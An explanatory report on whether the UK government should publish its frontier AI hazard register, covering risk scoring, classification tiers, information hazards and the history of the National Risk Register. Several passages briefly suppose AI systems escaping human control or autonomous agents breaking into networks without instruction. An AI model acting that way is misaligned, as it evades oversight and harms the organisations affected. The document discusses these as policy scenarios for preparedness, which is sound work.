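# Publishing or classifying a government register of frontier AI hazards

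## What a hazard register is and why a government might keep it secret

A hazard register is a list of dangers that an organisation keeps up to date to decide which ones to prepare for and who should do the work. Each entry describes one danger, usually with an estimate of how likely it is and how much damage it would do, and names an owner responsible for it. Hospitals, airlines and chemical plants keep such lists, and governments keep them for whole countries.

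The British government has two relevant registers. The National Risk Register, which covers risks from floods to terrorism, is the public version of a classified assessment and is written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The AI Risk Register covers only artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer in Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said it covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Ministers have not published it. Whether they should publish it, and how much of it, depends on what its entries contain and who would read them.

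### Hazards, risks and frontier AI

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a river, a virus or software that finds weaknesses in other software. A risk is a hazard combined with an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Official definitions of risk differ, which affects what goes on the register. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes missed budgets and even lucky gains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. British departments use the ISO 31000 wording for their own affairs, according to *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's handbook for its officials. The safety definition is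 a better fit for AI hazards, because the register's likely readers worry about being harmed and have little interest in a department's objectives.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. These systems are general-purpose, so one model can draft a contract, write code and answer a chemistry question. This makes a register of their hazards hard to complete. An inspector at a chemical plant can start from the substances on site, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI risk standards predate such systems, and that the science has changed too fast for a stable consensus to form.

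### What one entry contains

The table below shows the parts of an entry. Its pandemic figures come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the gap is an invented example.

| Field | What it holds | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The danger and its cause | A new pathogen spreads worldwide because people have no immunity |
| Scenario | The worst plausible version of the event | Up to half the population has symptoms |
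| Likelihood | The chance of that scenario within a set period | 5–25% over five years |
| Impact | A score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) | 5 |
| Safeguards | Measures already in place | National stockpiles, expert response teams |
| Gaps | What the safeguards leave uncovered | Too few staff to distribute the stockpile |
| Owner | The body that assesses the risk and answers for it | A government department |

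The UK government's Orange Book advises officials describing a risk to separate its cause, event and consequence, and not to record a consequence as if it were the risk. For example, "customers cannot reach their accounts" is a consequence. The event behind it might be a break-in to a bank's systems, and the cause might be an AI tool that helped an unskilled attacker find the way in. If the entry recorded only the consequence, the bank would not know what to prevent.

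The scenario is the "reasonable worst case", which planners define as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners can use long records to judge how severe a flood could plausibly be, but experts disagree about how severe frontier AI hazards could plausibly be. Two competent teams could therefore write very different scenarios for the same AI hazard and score them differently.

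Likelihood falls into five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. It is estimated over five years for accidents and natural events, but over two years for malicious acts, because threats from people change faster. Impact reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. This scoring applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government uses a different method for chronic risks, which do their damage over years and include the evolving impact of AI. An AI entry can therefore have a score out of five only if it describes an event, such as an attack carried out with AI, and leaves the slow social effects to another document.

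Under the Orange Book, officials ask whether the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is acceptable and, if not, what more to do. The gap is the difference between the remaining risk and the acceptable risk. Defenders and attackers would both turn to the gap field first. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines a risk's owner as the department or other government body responsible for assessing the risk's likelihood and impact.

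### Classification and the three versions

The UK Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sorts information into three tiers according to the harm a leak would do and the kind of adversary likely to want it. OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces. A leak would normally do moderate damage at worst, and staff need an ordinary pre-employment check to handle it. SECRET covers information whose loss could threaten life or seriously damage national security, foreign relations or financial stability, and regular access requires Security Check vetting. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive material that directly supports national security, and regular access requires Developed Vetting.

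OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within the OFFICIAL tier for information that officials do not intend to release and that would interest hostile parties, activists or the media. Officials can further restrict a document to named individuals by adding the instruction RECIPIENTS ONLY.

A register can be public, restricted or classified. Anyone can read a public register. The government shares a restricted one with named firms under conditions, and would naturally mark it OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. A classified one is marked SECRET or above, and only people with clearance can read it.

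The restricted version, shared at the OFFICIAL tier, would keep an entry from a lone criminal more reliably than from a hostile state. At that tier the Cabinet Office aims for "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection", and it accepts that foreign intelligence services may target such material with advanced methods. Moving the entry up to SECRET would fix this weakness, but it would require secure networks on dedicated infrastructure, which a small water company is unlikely to have.

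Under the policy, a collection of OFFICIAL records, such as a register, may need extra protection even where each record would do little harm if released alone. However, the policy also provides that a classification marking is not by itself a lawful reason to refuse a freedom of information request. Officials have to consider each request on its merits.

### Information hazards and uplift

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the usual vocabulary for the harm that publication can do. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps somebody to cause it. Of the many types it lists, the ones that matter for a register are data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards.

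If a teacher sets a quiz every Friday, her answer sheet is a data hazard, because its specific details would let a pupil cheat. The remark that she reuses old quizzes is an idea hazard. It contains no answers, but a pupil who hears it can work out how to get them. If the old quizzes have been in an open library folder for years, a notice asking pupils to leave that folder alone is an attention hazard, because it draws them to the folder even though it reveals nothing secret.

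Publishing facts that are already public can still create an attention hazard. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and must search among them for a good one, so anyone who points to the most promising saves him that search. People tend to overlook this hazard because the obvious defence of any publication is that its facts were already public.

How much a given piece of information matters depends on its uplift, which is how much it raises someone's chance of causing harm compared with what they could already do. In symbols:

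uplift = P(harm with the information) − P(harm without it)

In the classroom example, where getting full marks by cheating stands for causing harm, an answer sheet might raise a pupil's chance of full marks from 10% to 90%, an uplift of 80 percentage points. The same sheet adds almost nothing for a pupil who already copied the folder in the library. Uplift therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, so any estimate of it has to account for what the reader could already do.

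Some of the hazards in a frontier AI register consist of uplift from AI systems. For example, AI can automate cyber attacks and lower the barrier to entry, according to the UK government's guide. Publishing an entry may also provide uplift, but the amount can be very different from the uplift the entry describes. The statement that AI helps inexperienced attackers describes a serious danger, but an attacker learns almost nothing from it. The decision to publish a detail should therefore depend on how much uplift the detail itself would provide, however alarming its subject.

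### Two kinds of firm

A regulated developer is a company that builds frontier AI and would have legal duties because of the risks it creates. An exposed firm, such as a bank or a water company, has to protect itself against hazards that AI creates or worsens. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a similar distinction. They judged AI's users and the people it affects to be the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm (roughly a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion) within five years if business goes on as usual. These are judgements about events with no track record, so the exact figures are not reliable. But even if the true probabilities are much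 lower, both kinds of firm would have a reason to want the government's list.

A developer needs the register to state exactly which capability worries the government, at what level of that capability a duty begins, how officials test for it, and which safeguards they would accept. The developer knows its own model better than any official does, but it lacks intelligence about who is trying to misuse the model and doesn't know what the government has found in its competitors' systems.

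A bank needs to know what sort of event to expect, how likely and how bad it would be, how quickly it might unfold and what to do beforehand. Test results are of little use to it. The government's guide gives this type of advice for power cuts, telling firms to make sure that critical sites have working backup generators and to audit their supply chains. An AI equivalent need not be technical. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026), a trade press summary, says that a government paper reported in July 2026 that frontier AI had increased the speed and scale of cyber attacks. A bank's security chief could use that finding to shorten the time allowed for repairing known software flaws, without learning any attack methods.

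Some companies fall into both groups. A developer that runs its own data centres is also a target. The 2026 National Risk Register added entries for attacks on data infrastructure and for disruption to it.

### The case for publishing

A government needs the rest of society to help deal with national risks, and Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave this as the reason for a more open national register. In *Foreword*, Dowden (2023) promised businesses as much information as possible for their own planning and said that officials had left material out only where they had a specific reason. A restricted version reaches only the firms that somebody in government thought to name. The small company that maintains a water utility's billing software will not be on the list, and an attacker may well come in through that company. Publication reaches firms that no official has heard of, as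 well as their insurers, lenders and customers, who can then ask what a firm has done about a published danger.

Publication also lets regulated developers challenge the reasons for the duties they face. Suppose the government imposes a costly duty because a register entry lists models above some level of ability as dangerous. If the entry is secret, neither the company nor critics who think the level too lax can dispute it. The classification rules allow reasoned challenges to a marking, but only someone who already has the document can make one. Parliament and the press also cannot ask whether the owner of a risk has neglected it if they do not know that the risk has an owner. The Orange Book commits the government to being open about how it understands and handles risks to the public, with no exception for new technologies.

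Openness also helps to catch mistakes. The government already sends its risk assessments to panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities, partly to guard against groupthink. Some scores turn out to be wrong. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for losing the drinking water supply to the maximum, after analysis showed far greater effects on essential services than it had anticipated. Engineers have studied water supply for a very long time, whereas Ziosi and colleagues find no stable consensus on frontier AI. A few dozen cleared officials are therefore more likely to be wrong about AI hazards, and they have fewer people around them to notice.

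Secrecy can defeat its own purpose. Bostrom, who is not opposed to withholding information, observes that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who finds someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

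### The case for withholding

The better a hazard register is, the more dangerous it is to publish. Bostrom makes this point about defensive analysis in general, arguing that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A list of AI hazards with likelihoods, impacts and gaps gives an attacker the results of a search he would otherwise have to do himself, and officials did that search with access to intelligence and unreleased models. Even if the separate facts are public, the ranking is the valuable part. An attacker can also use a gap on the day he reads about it, while a utility may need years to close it. A government that withholds an entry can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible.

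Publishing may bring less benefit than its supporters hope, because the register protects only the firms that read it and act on it. If most firms never open it, publication mainly helps the readers who study it closely, some of whom are hostile.

A government might also keep a register secret so that officials write candidly. Those who expect their words to be published have reason to write that safeguards are "being strengthened" when they mean that the safeguards do not work. A department will hesitate to give its own risk a high score if the score will embarrass its minister. An internal register is meant to give bad news to people who can act on it, and softened entries defeat that purpose. This argument rests on a familiar guess about how officials behave under scrutiny. Dowden's examples of reasons to leave something out were national security and commercial confidentiality, not candour.

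Some of the information in a frontier AI register would also belong to developers or allied governments. Developers may let government testers examine models before release, and publishing the results can expose weaknesses to rivals and criminals. Allies share intelligence under agreements, and the Cabinet Office requires officials to protect it at least as strictly as British information of the same grade. Disclosing a foreign state's confidential information without authority can be an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if it causes damage. The practical consequences may be worse than the legal penalty, because a company or ally whose material is published can stop sharing it, and the next edition of the register, open or secret, would then be based on less information.

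## The National Security Risk Assessment and the National Risk Register

The Cabinet Office released the first National Risk Register in August 2008 and had issued nine more editions by July 2026. Each edition is based on a confidential assessment, now the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is the government's classified judgement of the most serious acute risks to the country. The two documents are a useful precedent for frontier AI because officials start from one body of evidence and decide, for each risk, how much of it outsiders may see.

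### How departments build the classified assessment

Officials compile the NSRA so that the country can prepare for emergencies. The Cabinet Office explains that they choose a representative range of risks rather than list every danger, because many emergencies have the same consequences and planners can prepare for those whatever the cause. For example, a hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm, a saboteur or a software fault cut the supply. The assessment can therefore leave out a danger that everyone involved takes seriously.

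To draw up the list, officials consult departments, the devolved governments, government scientists, and people in industry and universities. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an internal paper on the method that lists officials' reasons for excluding a risk. These include a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of the worst-case scenario occurring over the next one to two years, and an impact too small to challenge central government. Officials could also exclude a risk if a more likely risk would have much the same impact, if its description was too specific to assess, or if they had too little evidence to assess it.

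A frontier AI hazard could fail these tests even if it were likely and severe. If criminals used an AI system to shut down hospital computers, the damage would look much like that of an ordinary cyber attack on the health service, which already has an entry, so officials could reasonably treat the two as one. An accident in which people lost control of an AI system might fail the evidence test, since no country has a record of such emergencies. That test makes sense for planning, because officials need an estimate to decide how large a stockpile should be, but it can also keep a danger off the list simply because the danger is new.

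The same paper gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%. The correct figure is 0.001%, a hundred times larger, so an official who relied on the percentage would have kept risks that the rule was meant to exclude. The mistake may never have affected a decision, but a wider readership tends to catch errors like this.

Once departments and the Cabinet Office agree on the list, each risk's owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario with the help of experts. A risk gets more than one scenario if it could take different forms that would do very different damage or need different plans. For example, there are separate scenarios for coastal, river and surface water flooding.

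The owner scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of the seven dimensions of impact, according to how widespread, severe and long-lasting the harm would be. Officials then combine the results into one score. They count mainly the harm to the UK, even when the event happens abroad, so an accident at an AI company in California would be scored mainly on its effects in the UK. Each step up the scale represents a multiple of the harm at the step below, but the scale stops at 5. A pandemic, a national power cut and the loss of drinking water all score 5 in the 2026 edition, and an event that killed a million people, the threshold for catastrophe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, could score no higher.

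Outside experts then review the owner's work. The Cabinet Office groups them by theme, such as cyber attacks, or by type of impact, such as damage to essential services. They supply missing information, point out uncertainties and look for places where departments have scored similar harm differently. They challenge the scores, but the departments remain responsible for them. Each score also has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result.

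### Likelihood over two years and over five

Officials plot every risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. They estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural events over five years but of attacks over two years, so risks in the same box can have quite different chances of happening in any one year.

The difference is easy to work out if the yearly chance stays constant and what happens in one year does not affect the next. If P is the chance over a period of n years, the chance p in a single year is:

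p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For an accident in the 5–25% band, the annual probability ranges from 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.0%, to 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6%. For an attack, the exponent is 1/2, and the range is about 2.5% to 13.4%. The table applies the formula to every band.

| Score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, accident or natural event (five years) | Yearly chance, attack (two years) |
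|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

In any given year, an attack is roughly two and a half times as likely as an accident at the same point in the same band. For example, if officials put the chance of a cyber attack at 20% over two years, it scores a 4. The chance over five years would be about 43%, so the attack would score a 5 if they assessed it over five years, as they do floods.

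The UK government's guide recommends the matrix to businesses for comparing different threats accurately. A firm that uses it without adjusting for the two periods will give too little weight to attacks. The error would be larger if AI tools made attacks easier each year, because the yearly chance would rise and the formula, which assumes a constant chance, would understate the five-year figure.

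The verbal labels can also mislead. The guide calls a likelihood of 4 "High". The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) matches the same score to "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to express probabilities in words. Both labels are defensible, since a pandemic with a 10% chance of happening is unlikely, but 10% is still very high for a pandemic. A company director who saw only one of the labels could draw the wrong conclusion.

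Departments estimate the likelihood of an accident from data and modelling. For an attack, they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. Better AI tools would mainly raise attackers' capability, and for many risks at once. The published score reflects only the combined result, so a reader who sees it rise cannot tell whether the cause was AI, a new enemy or a newly found weakness.

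The method also assumes that somebody intends each attack. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. If one broke into a company's network without being told to, officials would have to decide whether the event was malicious. Their answer would determine whether they estimated its likelihood over two years or five.

### What successive editions disclosed

The early registers contained little detail about deliberate attacks. The 2015 edition, for example, grouped malicious risks into broad categories, so readers could see which types of attack worried the government but not the individual scenarios.

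The largest change came in August 2023. In his foreword to that year's UK *National Risk Register*, Dowden wrote that officials had for the first time taken it directly from the classified assessment, the 2022 NSRA. Officials had just dropped chronic risks from the NSRA, so the public register also lost dangers such as antimicrobial resistance and organised crime.

The January 2025 edition contained 89 risks under nine themes. It was the first to follow a new process in which departments reassess risks as evidence arrives rather than on a fixed cycle. In the foreword, Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, promised to share risk information as openly as possible, partly so that people could scrutinise the government's assessments. It also listed what had changed since 2023, which helps planners who already have the earlier edition.

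The 14 July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register (NRR) contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Its guide describes the approach as "transparent by default", but the guide's section on conflict says that "some highly sensitive areas are not published or individually listed in the NRR".

The wording covers two practices. Officials can leave a risk out, so readers do not know that the government has assessed it. They can also group several risks and publish one position on the matrix for all of them. The Cabinet Office explained the grouping in 2023 as a balance between openness and "protecting sensitive information, for example relating to national security or commercial considerations". It added that the grouped risks share similar exposure and need similar capabilities, so a planner could treat them together anyway. Neither edition's explanation includes a test that an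 outsider could use to judge whether a particular risk was sensitive enough to withhold.

### What the public version leaves out of an entry

The government publishes some fields of an entry in full, gives others less precisely and withholds the rest. The table compares the classified and public versions.

| Field | Classified assessment | Public register |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A worst-case scenario for every risk | A summary for most risks, with some sensitive ones left out |
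| Likelihood of an accident | A percentage over five years | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Likelihood of an attack | Judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability, merged into a percentage over two years | A score from 1 to 5, sometimes averaged over several risks |
| Impact | Scores from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions | One overall score from 1 to 5, also sometimes averaged |
| Confidence | A rating, with reasons | Lines on the matrix that show the range of uncertainty |

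The 2025 edition has separate entries for physical attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and civil nuclear sites, but the matrix shows only one average score for physical attacks on infrastructure. The average likelihood fell from 4 to 3 between 2023 and 2025. A gas company cannot tell from this whether the threat to gas sites fell, or whether it stayed the same while the threat to another type of site dropped sharply.

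The scale makes the problem worse. Three targets that each score 3 for likelihood have the same average as three that score 5, 3 and 1. A score of 5 means a chance above 25% and a score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, so the most likely attack in the second group is more than 125 times as likely as the least likely one. Averaging keeps both attackers and the firm that owns the target from learning which target the government thinks is most exposed.

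The public register also lists capabilities that responders might need. The Cabinet Office describes the list as a high-level overview and says that it is not complete. A planner can learn from it that a certain emergency would call for specialist teams or temporary shelter, but not whether the country has enough of either.

The contents page of the 2025 National Risk Register lists the assassination of a public figure, cyber attacks on civil nuclear sites and the total loss of the transatlantic telecommunications cables, so officials evidently do not think that naming a danger reveals much. Any hostile state could have thought of these, so the titles give it almost no help, while the owner of a cable gains an official reason to spend money on protecting it.

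Withholding a field can attract attention, however. In its 2025 list of changes, the government recorded that it had removed the matrix from the entry on malicious drone incidents, but gave no reason. Anyone with the 2023 edition could look up the old scores and work out that officials had become more cautious about this risk in particular. This is a small case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it arose because the register had previously published scores for drones.

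### Who outside central government reads the classified version

The NSRA has readers outside Whitehall. The government's 2025 edition names among them the local resilience forums, in which an area's emergency services, councils and health bodies plan for disasters together. England has 38 and Wales has 4, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. Hundreds of experts, some of them independent, also contribute to the assessment, and McFadden wrote that he had brought in outsiders to examine the classified documents.

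Private firms are not on the list of users, though some have a related role. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main British law on emergency planning, obliges many utilities and transport operators to cooperate with the forums and share information with them. People from industry also sit on the expert panels. Banks and AI developers have no comparable role under the Act, so their planners would normally have to work from the public register.

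Each forum publishes its own local version, called a Community Risk Register. The guide to the 2026 edition gives sample priorities from all 38 English forums. Gloucestershire's include cybersecurity for local services, and London's include the resilience of the financial system. AI does not appear in any of the 38 samples, although the Thames Valley forum mentions a growing reliance on technology.

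### Where AI appears

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis did not promise that it would. He replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to the unpublished AI Risk Register, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps.

The edition that followed in July appears to have no AI entry. None of the titles in the 2025 edition mentions AI. According to the Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, officials then removed one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, and added seven. This raises the total from 89 to 95, which matches the published figure. The guide describes the new entries as interference in democracy, cyber attacks on water and on data infrastructure,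 disruption to data infrastructure, digital resilience failure, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. AI could contribute to several of these, but none is defined by it.

The UK government instead deals with AI in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, a separate assessment of slow-moving dangers. The analysis covers 26 risks and lists AI under technology and cyber security, alongside changing cyber threats and the dominance of a few global technology companies. Ministers published it for the same professional readers as the register, including businesses.

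Chronic risks still affect the scores of acute ones. Whenever departments update the NSRA or the public register, they must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in sudden emergencies and make them worse. The government's AI examples have become more concrete. In 2023 the Cabinet Office cited misinformation, and lower economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. The 2026 guide cites automated cyber attacks.

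This arrangement works fairly well for an exposed firm. A retail bank can find entries for a cyber attack on a retail bank and for a technological failure at one, and it needs much the same backups whether or not the attacker used AI. But it cannot learn from them how much AI has raised the chance of an attack, which would help it decide how soon to act.

A regulated developer learns much less from the register. It does not specify which model capabilities concern the government or how dangerous a model would have to be before anyone intervened. The effect of AI on biological weapons, for instance, would fall within the entries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has said that AI is "supercharging" risks of this kind, according to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026). The entries on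 such attacks give a developer a scenario to prepare for but no threshold against which to test a model.

The label "chronic" also fits some AI hazards poorly, because they could cause sudden emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) describes plans for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. Officials expect that such incidents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually handle. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, are working out how to respond. Ministers are also considering how firms might report serious incidents and near misses.

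If officials are planning an emergency response to runaway AI agents, they already treat such an incident as an acute risk in practice. They could still have good reasons to keep it out of the register, such as a lack of evidence to score it. But a published scenario can be useful without a precise likelihood. The hospitals and utilities that the October announcement is meant to protect would benefit from knowing what sort of incident officials are planning for and how many hours they would have to react.

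### Criticism of the secrecy, and the government's replies

In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee thought the government's process was too secretive and called for it to publish the assessment by default, with exceptions only where disclosure would directly endanger national security. The 2023 register moved in that direction, since officials based it on the NSRA itself. This fell short of the committee's recommendation, because the assessment stayed classified and the government kept commercial confidentiality as a second reason to withhold information.

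The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office at about the same time. It recommended that officials consider several scenarios for a risk and consult a wider range of outside experts. The 2022 assessment added scenarios for some risks and used themed groups of internal and external reviewers. Officials also lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural events from the one to two years used in the older internal paper to five years.

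Expert review is the government's main alternative to publication. It brings in criticism without informing attackers, and on highly technical subjects a few good reviewers may find more errors than thousands of casual readers. But officials choose the reviewers. A reviewer who loses an argument over a classified score also cannot take it to the press or Parliament, so the department can ignore the advice with little consequence.

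The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by Baroness Hallett, was published in July 2024. It found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic because planners had concentrated on influenza, and it criticised their dependence on a single worst-case scenario. It recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios, that "red teams" of outsiders challenge official thinking, and that governments publish the lessons of each emergency exercise within three months.

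The government responded in January 2025, when it also issued the new National Risk Register. McFadden pointed to the external experts examining the classified assessments and to a national programme of exercises. The National Risk Register said the government was changing its worst-case scenarios to include several varied versions. It also defended part of the old approach, arguing that any disease that spreads through the air would share features with influenza, so the plans would overlap considerably.

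The influenza error somewhat weakens the argument for publication. Before 2023 the public registers based their pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, so anyone could have objected to it for more than a decade before Covid-19. If publication reliably exposed bad assumptions, it should have exposed this one. Perhaps too few specialists read the register, or perhaps the summary was too thin for them to see how much depended on influenza. Some may have objected, but nobody in government had a duty to answer them. A published AI entry would need a way for outside criticism to reach the entry's owner, who would have to reply.

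A similar dispute arose over a separate government assessment of how ecosystem collapse could threaten national security. Murray's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* describes a report in *The Times* that the published version was abridged. The newspaper said it had seen the full text, which included a reasonable worst-case scenario of mass migration and conflict, and that the public version lacked references to food system collapse and nuclear war. This is one newspaper's account, and the government may have had sound reasons for the cuts. But once a fuller version leaks, readers have grounds to wonder what the government has removed from its other public documents.

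The House of Lords National Resilience Committee made a broader complaint in November 2026, writing that ministers should "stop being squeamish" about telling the public what threats the country faces, and that people do not have a full picture of hostile activity by Russia, China and Iran. It argued that the evidence suggests the public would respond to openness with trust rather than alarm. It also criticised existing plans for treating emergencies one at a time, when a real crisis might combine several. That criticism applies to the register's format, published or not, because a matrix gives each risk its own dot and does not show which disasters would trigger others.

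### Whether firms use the public register

There is little evidence on how many firms read the register or act on it. The UK government's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered more than 10,000 adults between February and May 2026. A survey of that kind can show how well households have prepared, but not whether a water company's planners opened the register or changed anything because of it.

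Available signs suggest that many firms are not closely involved. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that businesses "sit on the fringes" of national planning, although it was judging the whole system and not only the register. The documents are also hard to read. The 2025 edition runs to more than 180 pages, and in 2026 the government added a 24-page guide for new readers, which it said was meant to demystify the method.

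The guide is easier to act on than the matrix. It gives advice for six prominent risks, and most of it does not depend on secret information. For example, it advises firms to check how long they could operate with many staff absent, and to test whether their plans would work during a power cut and a water shortage at the same time. Neither step requires knowing the likelihood scores. Smaller firms, which are least likely to have anyone who can interpret a risk matrix, may get more from two pages of advice like this than from a fuller release of the NSRA.

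## The UK government's unpublished AI Risk Register

The National Risk Register has no scored AI scenario, but civil servants have written AI scenarios for a separate AI Risk Register, which began as a document for people outside government to use. Ministers told Parliament in February 2024 that they would publish it. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published any of it or explained why.

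### The plan and the promise

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AI policy when the register began. Its March 2023 white paper (DSIT, 2023) left AI to the existing regulators, each within its own field. The government proposed a "Central Risk Function" to catch hazards that crossed several fields and might otherwise be no regulator's responsibility, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *UK government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI white paper* (2023), explains.

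Regulators would draw on a society-wide register for their own risk assessments, according to JD Supra's legal summary *The UK's New AI Proposals*. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the government's longer-term plans included publishing a draft of the register for consultation. The government therefore planned from the start to show the register to outsiders, though only as a draft.

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, in autumn 2023 and introduced the register the same year. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), DSIT's 6 February reply to feedback on the white paper, describes the register as a "single source of truth on AI risks" for regulators, departments and "external groups". DSIT promised a "targeted consultation" that year to make sure the register covered the full range of risks. In a statement the same day, a minister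 said the consultations would take place "from spring" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

DSIT could have held a targeted consultation without publishing anything, because officials choose whom to ask. Its list of tasks for 2024 included "targeted engagement" on the register but not publication. Two weeks later, on 19 February, a minister answered an MP who had asked whether the secretary of state would publish the list of risks. The minister said the government had committed to "engaging and publishing the risk register" and that a call for evidence on the recorded risks would begin in spring 2024. When asked in a follow-up question how many risks the register contained, the minister gave no number but repeated the commitment to publish and said that this would "commence from Spring 2024". Both replies are on Parallel Parliament.

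Both replies traced the commitment to the white paper, which had offered a draft for consultation. It is therefore unclear whether ministers ever intended to release the full entries with their scores or only a list of risks for comment. They seem to have released neither, and there appears to have been no open call for evidence on the register before the prime minister called a general election in May 2024.

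### Answers under the next government

Since Labour won the July 2024 election, its ministers have described the register several times without repeating the commitment. In September 2024 an MP asked whether the government planned to introduce an AI risk register. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, replied that one had existed since 2023 and that it helped the government track and reduce risks.

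In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether and when ministers would introduce the register their predecessors had announced. Lord Vallance gave much the same description and added that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks". This seems to be the closest a Labour minister has come to discussing publication, and it commits the government to nothing. Both questioners seem to have believed that the register did not exist yet, although officials had started it about a year earlier.

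Jarvis did not mention publication in his February 2026 answer. A week later Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered a question about how the government had assessed the risks of advanced AI by pointing to the National Security Strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked whether the government's modelling of frontier risks was adequate, he again referred to AISI's work. He did not mention the register in either answer, although it was the government's main list of such risks.

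The register may have gone unpublished because ministers decided its contents were too sensitive, because a new government had other priorities, or because nobody ever made a decision. A lapsed promise is harder to contest than a refusal because there is no stated reason to dispute.

### What is publicly known of its contents

The register lists individual AI risks with the likelihood and impact of each. In September and December 2024 ministers said that these risks spanned national security, the economy and society. By February 2026 Jarvis's description also included defence. Officials may have widened the register, or the Cabinet Office may just have described it more fully. If it now covers military matters, ministers would find it harder to publish in full than the cross-economy list DSIT described in 2024.

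Saqib Bhatti, a DSIT minister in the previous government, outlined the method in February 2024. The team looks at factors that affect many risks, such as what models can do, how widely people use them, how companies release them and who might misuse them. It also considers how far existing safeguards reduce each risk "and where gaps remain", so officials have presumably recorded gaps. Bhatti also said that the team finds an owner in government for each risk, while DSIT handles safeguards that apply across many risks. The owners' names are not public.

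The AI register's scoring scale is also unknown, and the government uses more than one. Its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for civil servants who buy or build AI products, gives the top likelihood score of 5 to anything with a probability above 80%. The National Risk Register gives a 5 to anything above 25%. An event with a 30% chance would score 3 on the toolkit's scale and 5 on the national one. If ministers released the AI register's scores without its scale, readers could badly misjudge the risks.

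According to the toolkit, the team is preparing common scenarios and mapping the causes of risks so that departments can deal with causes instead of effects. In return, the guidance encourages departments to share their own AI risk logs with the team. The government has published the method and form for recording risks in its own projects, but not the entries in the national register.

### Who owns the register now

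DSIT no longer exists as a separate department. On 22 July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that other departments would take over its functions. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigns AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office. *The fall of DSIT*, an article in the trade publication Verdict, reports that AI regulation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The fact sheet does not mention the register or the Central AI Risk Function.

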